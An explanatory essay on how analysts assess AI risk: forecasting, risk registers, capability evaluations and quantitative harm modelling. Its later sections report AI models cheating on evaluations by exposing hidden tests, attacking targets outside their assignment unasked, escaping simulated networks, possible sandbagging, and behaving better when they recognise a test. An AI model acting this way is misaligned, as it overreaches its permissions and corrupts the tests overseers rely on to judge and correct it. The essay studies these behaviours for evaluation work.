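After the failures over Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western agencies also adopted structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to stop analysts from settling too early on a favourite explanation. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Suppose analysts want to know why a foreign AI laboratory has stopped publishing papers. It may have made a breakthrough, its government may have ordered secrecy, or its best researchers may have left. The analysts put these hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, and rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The lack of papers fits all three hypotheses, so they set it aside. They then add up only the negative ratings for each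 hypothesis and favour the one whose total is closest to zero.

Ignoring the positive ratings can give odd results, as an example from Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, shows:

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

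The method prefers B, although four of the five items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B.

Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, had just taken a course in it and used it on the task, while the others were untrained and worked as they liked. All read about a detained man from a fictional region with four tribes and judged the probability that he belonged to each. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, so the researchers could compare their answers with those from Bayes' theorem, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

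Analysts who used the technique were off by 26 percentage points on average and those who didn't by 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but came to 177% with the technique and 154% without it. Answering 25% for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points. The technique made analysts much better at recognising which traits were informative, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

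Simple arithmetic helped more. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100% and then averaged all 50 analysts, the error fell from 23 points to 9.

The test was a neat puzzle with exact figures and no deception, and most of the analysts had little experience, so it may have missed benefits that appear in messier work. Karvetski and Mandel partly checked this in 2020 with 227 people and evidence from sources of varying reliability, and the technique still did not make the participants' judgements more coherent. The technique may be worth keeping as a way to lay out evidence for a colleague to check, but there is little reason to trust its ranking of the hypotheses.

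### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence on what improves judgement comes from a forecasting contest run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university-based teams forecast world events, with typical questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. More than 2,000 volunteers joined in its first year, and its forecasters covered 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average.

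The organisers used the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error, added up over the possible outcomes. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5, and lower scores are better. Good Judgment randomly assigned volunteers to train or not, and to work alone or in teams. It also put the top 2% from the first year into elite teams of "superforecasters". Average scores in the second year, for questions open at least a month, were:

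| Forecasters | First week of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone were at first barely more accurate than someone who always answered 50%. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave about 65% to the outcome that then happened would score 0.25. The superforecasters' lead did not shrink in their second year, though it would have if they had merely been lucky. The training took about 45 minutes, and *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) puts its benefit at 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments.

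A larger gain came from how the team combined the forecasts. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that the project's best method beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. They credit training, teamwork and recruiting better forecasters with about 10% each, and the statistical method for combining forecasts with a further 35%. That method pushed the average away from 50%, because each forecaster holds only part of the available information. If two people start at 50% and each reaches 70% from separate clues, someone with both clues should reach about 84%.

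Intelligence agencies can't assume they would gain as much. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the project's questions were about events a month to a year away, and the organisers chose questions where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. An agency estimating a rival's programme may have to look ten years ahead and judge things that nobody ever confirms.

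One study compared ordinary intelligence reports with a prediction market in which US analysts traded on the outcomes of events. The market scored better, at 0.19 against 0.25 (lower is more accurate). But the reports rarely gave numbers, so five other analysts had to read them and guess the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found that the five analysts' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, also scored 0.19. The reports may therefore have scored worse because their words were hard to turn into numbers.

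### Warning signs chosen in advance

Agencies that expect a surprise attack or a secret weapon often list the warning signs beforehand, partly so that nobody can explain each one away as it appears. A sign is useful only if it's much more common when the danger is real. Suppose analysts give a 10% chance that a foreign company is secretly building a huge computing centre. If they would see unusual purchases of electrical transformers 80% of the time when the company is building one and 20% of the time when it isn't, seeing the purchases raises their estimate to 31%. If they would see the purchases 60% of the time even when it isn't, their estimate rises only to 13%.

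In the early 1980s, the KGB feared that NATO was planning a nuclear first strike and told its officers in London to count the lit windows at government ministries at night. Lit windows were weak evidence of an attack, because officials work late for many reasons. Israeli intelligence made the opposite mistake in 1973. It saw Egyptian forces massing at the Suez Canal before they attacked on 6 October, but held to a theory that Egypt would wait until it had better aircraft and missiles.

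Missing information can also be evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Flyorov was right to suspect secret work, but the lack of papers alone was weak evidence because the war had disrupted all kinds of research.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends early-warning indicators for AI and advises policymakers to consider whether evidence of a danger would arrive in time to act on it. Even a reliable sign is a poor basis for a warning if it appears only after a rival has finished developing the technology.

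### Scoring national risks

Some governments also rank very different dangers against each other. The UK's National Risk Register plots each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that they think is plausible. They estimate the chance that it will occur within two years for attacks, or five years for accidents and natural events. The lowest level of likelihood is below 0.2% and the highest is above 25%. Officials also score the scenario's impact, including deaths and economic cost.

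Kaplan and Garrick wanted a full list of scenarios for each hazard, but the register includes only one. Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance of killing 100 people and a 0.1% chance of killing 100,000. The first scenario accounts for five expected deaths and the second for 100, so a register that included only the more likely one would leave out most of the expected deaths. The 2017 register described a severe influenza pandemic and, separately, an outbreak of a new infectious disease that might kill up to 100 people. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The public inquiry criticised the government for relying too heavily on a single influenza scenario.

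Critics had already questioned the scoring. Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment 'flawed'* reports that, before the 2015 defence review, the House of Commons Defence Committee objected that the government, in ranking threats in tiers, assumed it could reliably predict which ones would materialise. In 2021 a House of Lords committee complained that the government looked only two years ahead, neglected rare but extreme events, and paid too little attention to how vulnerable the country was. The government later extended the period to five years for risks that don't involve an attacker.

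The Federation of American Scientists instead multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, so the calculation includes the country's weaknesses. Multiplying doesn't solve the problem of adversaries who adapt, and with AI the factors can overlap. In the Federation's example, weak oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability that could let the system itself become a threat.

The UK's 2023 register listed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden event, and did not place it on the grid. This avoided inventing a number but left ministers without a way to compare AI with a pandemic.

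The United States faced the same difficulty in 2024. A 2022 law required estimates of how likely global catastrophes were over the next 30 years, and the research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. It covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND judged that the risk from AI would probably grow over the next decade, and treated AI largely as something that could worsen other dangers, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen or by destabilising nuclear deterrence. It also considered people losing control to AI systems. Astronomers' records of asteroid impacts support a numerical probability, but nothing comparable exists for AI. RAND did not give a number for an AI catastrophe, and was right not to, because a number would have hidden that difference in evidence.

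### Judging foreign AI programmes

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, covers everything from chips and data centres to models, their uses and foreign governments' AI policies, where these threaten American security or competitiveness. It also tells the State Department to develop a plan for sharing the findings with allies. (Its orders on testing concern AI that American agencies use themselves.)

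Analysts can test some foreign AI directly, which they could never do with deployed Soviet missiles. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can run them. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance, which is a reason to have the tests repeated independently. A test of a published model shows what its maker could do at least some weeks earlier, and the company may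 have a better unreleased model.

For unreleased systems, analysts have to work from outside signs:

| | What outsiders can see | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, export licences, smuggling cases | Chips bought through third countries or rented abroad |
| Power | Satellite photographs of data centres, grid connections | What the computers are running |
| Staff | Papers, job advertisements, moves between companies | Who works on secret projects |
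| Algorithms | Published methods and released models | Unpublished improvements |
| Internal use | Occasional company statements | How much work the company's own AI is doing |

Power is perhaps the easiest to quantify. If each AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 100-megawatt data centre can run roughly 70,000 of them. That limits how much computation the company can do there, but not how good its models are. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. An analyst whose knowledge of a rival's algorithms is two years old could therefore misjudge the computation the rival needs by a factor of eight, or about 3 to 28 across that range. The uranium estimates of 1949 had a similar weakness,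 since analysts were guessing at an input and did not know how efficiently the rival was using it.

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had used 2,048 chips and cost about $5.6 million, far less than many people thought such a model needed. The figure left out earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. It had been public for a month when alarmed investors sold shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Spying would have added little, because the evidence was already public and most people had not worked out what it meant.

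### How well have experts forecast AI?

Analysts who want to know what a rival's AI will be able to do in two years need a forecast of AI progress in general, and people have a poor record of making such forecasts. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and it solved 50.3%. They expected a score of 57.1% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and the best model scored 67.5%. On one measure, recognising images altered to fool the model, progress was slightly slower than they expected.

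Superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and border clashes didn't carry over well to AI, which was improving unusually fast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and specialists in several catastrophic risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

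Forecasts of AI's effects on work have often erred the other way. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would do any work a man could do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. A model can score well on a benchmark just by doing the task, but replacing a radiologist also requires regulatory approval, hospital funding and a machine that can handle the rest of the job. An agency should therefore make separate forecasts of what a foreign model will be able to do and when a foreign army or company will rely on it.

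Forecasters' track records have not settled the larger disagreement about AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists typically put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the questions whose outcomes were known, it found no relationship between participants' accuracy and their views about long-run risk.

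## What does testing an AI model show about its dangers?

Analysts who distrust forecasts can still test existing models. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when testers get the best performance they can from it. Current AI risk assessment relies heavily on these evaluations, but measuring how often a model would do something dangerous unasked requires a different kind of test.

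### How testers run an evaluation

Testers begin by choosing a threat. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two threats, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself onto computers outside anyone's control and keeps running. Letting a model try either would be unsafe, so testers look for harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as training a small machine-learning model or finding a flaw in a program.

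Testers need access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it answers. Testers want the guardrails off because refusals would hide abilities that an attacker might still reach by tricking the model or stealing its weights. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions at their request, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that rested on confidential information.

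Testers then try to get the model to perform its best, a step they call elicitation. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results, and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. In the process that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the model next makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Programs and people then check the results for cheating. The thousand or so attempts could finish in a day, but breakdowns and checks extend the process to at least a week or two.

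A raw score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks as the model while being timed. The testers also estimate how far off the result might be, since different tasks or another round of attempts would have given a different score.

### Task suites and the time horizon

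METR summarizes its results in a single number. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

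p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which comes close to METR's early 2026 curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the predictions are:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
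| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. With so few long tasks, the 12-hour estimate was uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and did not take the estimate literally.

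METR (2026) also checked how much its own choices affected the estimate. Excluding publicly available tasks cut it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and the drop came mostly from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved cut the estimate to 9 hours, even though this could only improve the model's record, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on easy tasks. The human times are also rough, and METR estimates that about 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length.

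The suite soon became too easy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in early April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Failures on long tasks determine the upper end of the curve, so if a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, its horizon might be 20 hours or 200. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the suite was still far from too easy if models had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He is right that reliability matters to anyone who wants to hand over a job, and the table shows that the tasks are much shorter at 80%. But a 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

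*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results using a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

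A horizon measured on software doesn't always carry over to other work. METR (2026) found horizons of similar length in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen. Even in software, the suite's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, because each is self-contained and a program can grade it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

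Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. Naam has a good case about ordinary jobs, but the gap between test results and practice may be smaller for dangerous uses, because some attacks, like METR's tasks, have a clear test of success, such as whether a stolen password works.

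### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking on cyber ranges, which are closed networks of simulated computers. One range imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI's estimates of how long a human expert would need have ranged from 14 to 20 hours. Counting steps gives a model credit for partial progress, which a pass-or-fail task does not. AISI's results up to April 2026 include:

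| Model | Tokens allowed per attempt | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Only the token limit changed between the two rows for Opus 4.6, so the score depends heavily on how much the testers spend. Stopping at 10 million tokens would have understated Opus 4.6's ability, and an attacker could go further by spending more money, without any extra skill.

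AISI's test range is easier than many real targets because it has no human defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has a way in, but not that it could break into a well-defended organization such as a bank. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Irregular, a private security firm, tested the newer GPT-6 Astra and saw successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases but none on fully hardened targets. Astra also solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges.

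### Trials with people

Cyber ranges measure what a model does by itself, but a biological attack would still need someone to do the laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts at each task. They had to pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

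The main comparison had little power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both predictions were far too high. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

On measures of partial progress, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI grew cells, against 62.5% of those without. This last comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

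AI made a much larger difference to biology tasks done on a computer than to those done in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it did not help on one test of long written answers. Such tests leave out manual skill gained through practice, and a novice in a laboratory may not recognise bad advice. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the participants who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model.

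The trial doesn't show the worst case, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A skilled person with a newer or specialised model might gain much more than these novices did. The newest model in the trial was already six months old when the results appeared in February 2026, and the results of a trial this long will nearly always be about models that are no longer the best. A real attack would be harder in one way, though, because the attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which participants did not.

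### What a model tends to do

In a capability evaluation, testers tell a model to do something and push it to succeed. In a test of tendencies, they give the model an ordinary job with an opportunity to misbehave, and count how often it does. Pushing the model towards misbehaviour would spoil the result.

In September 2026 AISI reported results from simulated tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

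OpenAI's own simulation suggested the opposite ranking. On internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600 and one in 740.

Both results can be right. Most coding jobs give a model little opportunity to attack anyone, so they reveal little about what it does when it has one. Completing an attack also takes skill. If Sol and Astra were equally inclined to attack but Sol failed more often, Astra would have the higher rate of completed attacks. A test of tendencies should therefore count attempts as well as completed attacks, and it should describe the setting, because the rate may be very different elsewhere.

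A capability evaluation can also reveal tendencies by accident. OpenAI describes a test in which UK AISI told agents to take over three simulated networks and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the simulated networks, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI admitted that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, CyberScoop reports. The events show that the behaviour is possible, but AISI cautioned that it could not say how likely it is in other settings.

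### Why success proves more than failure

When a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, the test shows that it has that ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a lack of ability, a broken tool, a poor scaffold or too few tokens. Even with a perfect setup, a model may fail by chance. If it fails all six of its attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, because a model with that rate would fail six times in a row about one time in 20.

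Attackers can make more attempts than testers do. If a model had an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt, it would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. In practice, a model's attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying would help mainly with the rest.

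A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for this in GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, which it judged unlikely, and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. The first check works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and the second depends on OpenAI's honesty and knowledge.

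A model's success on a test can also mislead, because the model may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST, the US standards agency, is also building an evaluation platform around exclusive data.

A model may also get a high score by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes packed its early submissions with code that revealed a task's hidden tests, and once extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

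| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

No row gives Sol's true ability. Counting cheating as failure ignores the chance that Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with a skill the tasks weren't meant to measure, although a hacker could use the ability to find hidden answers. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the independent test contributed less to this conclusion than readers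 might expect.

### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can now tell a test from real use, and they may behave better during the test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

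Models may also suspect that they are being tested, even when nobody asks them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in 58% of samples, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's own automated audits found such remarks in about 13% of Sonnet 4.5's transcripts. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic also looked for unwritten suspicions, and found signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. These rates come from different scenarios and detection methods, so they do not form a trend. For a more direct comparison, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

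A model's ability to recognise tests can distort their results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 60% of runs, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the next version suspects a test in 90% of runs, they will measure 0.5% and may report a large improvement, although the model would behave the same in real use. There is some evidence that suspicion affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test recognition in Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

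A model that shows no misbehaviour in a test may be behaving better, or it may have become better at recognising tests. METR was partly reassured by how openly Sol cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks testers can't tell which explanation is right from an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

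## How are test results turned into an estimate of harm?

Even a perfect test would measure only the hazard. To estimate the harm, analysts combine the test result with how many people would misuse the AI model, whom they would attack and how well their victims would defend themselves. Analysts do this with a risk model, which sets out the chain of causes from the hazard to the harm and gives estimated numbers for its links.

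### From a success rate to dollars a year

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 50 criminal groups attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each group makes 4 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million on average. Then AI attracts ten more groups, lets each of them attack more often and doubles the success rate:

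| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $72 million |

Harm rises 3.6-fold, although the success rate only doubles. An evaluator who measured only the gain in hacking skill would expect $40 million in harm. Hacking tests don't measure how many more people will take up ransomware because AI has made it easier.

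An attack's success rate is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of breaking into a company, a 40% chance of then spreading through its network, a 50% chance of avoiding detection and a 50% chance of locking the files. Its overall success rate is 2%. If AI raises the chance of breaking in to 40% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 4%. Making the break-in certain to succeed would multiply the original rate by five, while doing the same for a step that already works half the time would only double it. Analysts therefore look for the steps at which people without AI usually fail.

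### The scenario method in six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a full version of this calculation in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at or with SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and developed the method by modeling cyber attacks.

They begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists for cyber attacks allow 560 combinations. They narrow these to nine by favouring attacks that have been common in the past, dropping implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and looking for those where AI might make a difference.

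The second step is to break each scenario into the four factors in the example, and the chance of success into stages. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods grouped under 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or stealing data. They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. Finer stages are easier to match to a test, but the analyst then has to guess which route an attacker would take. An expert who is asked a broader question, such as whether a foreign intelligence service would get into a network, can allow for routes that nobody has listed.

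Next, they estimate the baseline harm without AI. They use police reports, security companies' data and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. These sources give poor information on success rates, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often hide attacks. A specialist reviews each scenario. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues altered 3 of the 12 probabilities before sending them to him, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer would catch a gross error, but not a mistake that most of the profession shares.

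The fourth step is to pick an indicator, a measurable sign of what an AI system could contribute. The researchers use benchmarks because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model, while a trial with people takes months. From more than 20 cyber benchmarks, they picked Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and selected about five from each benchmark. The ranking assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which isn't always true.

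Then they ask experts how each factor would change with AI. For example, if a given task is the hardest that an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is it that a criminal group using the system would break in? This structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists is called expert elicitation. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the true value lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers, then revise them privately.

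Finally, they turn the answers into curves and combine them. For a probability they use a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). With α = 4 and β = 6, for example, the mean is 40%, and there is a 90% chance that the value lies between 17% and 66%. For quantities such as damage they use a related curve, called PERT, with a minimum a, a peak m and a maximum b:

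mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If damage per attack ranges from $2 million to $12 million, with a most likely value of $4 million and a mean of $5 million, multiplying the experts' best guesses would use the $4 million figure and understate the expected harm.

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each curve and multiplies them. One draw in the ransomware example might be 45 groups, 7 attempts, a 3% success rate and $6 million, which gives $57 million. Another might be 80 groups, 5 attempts, 6% and $8 million, which gives $192 million. After many draws, analysts can estimate the chance that harm exceeds any given figure. In each draw, Murray and colleagues take every value from the same randomly chosen expert to avoid combining one expert's pessimism about the number of attackers with another's optimism about the success rate.

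### Results for cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the nine scenarios. It compared the baseline with the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and with a hypothetical system that could solve every task.

The AI of 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical system generally raised it further. The largest increase with the 2025 AI was in phishing by amateurs, who trick people by email into sending money. The factor that contributed most to the change varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per group. Neither novices nor experts consistently benefited more from AI.

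The phishing result is weakly supported because neither benchmark tests persuasion. The estimators had to infer how much AI helps with writing deceptive emails from scores on hacking tasks and whatever else they knew about AI.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI lowered the expected harm. This is odd, since a competent attacker can stop using a tool that doesn't help. Murray and colleagues suggest this happened because the estimators expected AI tools to slow attackers down or mislead them, and because they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the example above, narrowing the damage range from $2–12 million to $3–5 million lowers the mean from $5 million to $4 million without changing the best guess. At least part of the fall is therefore probably an artefact of how the estimators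 expressed uncertainty.

Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by simulating five security specialists with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, which both estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the model's.

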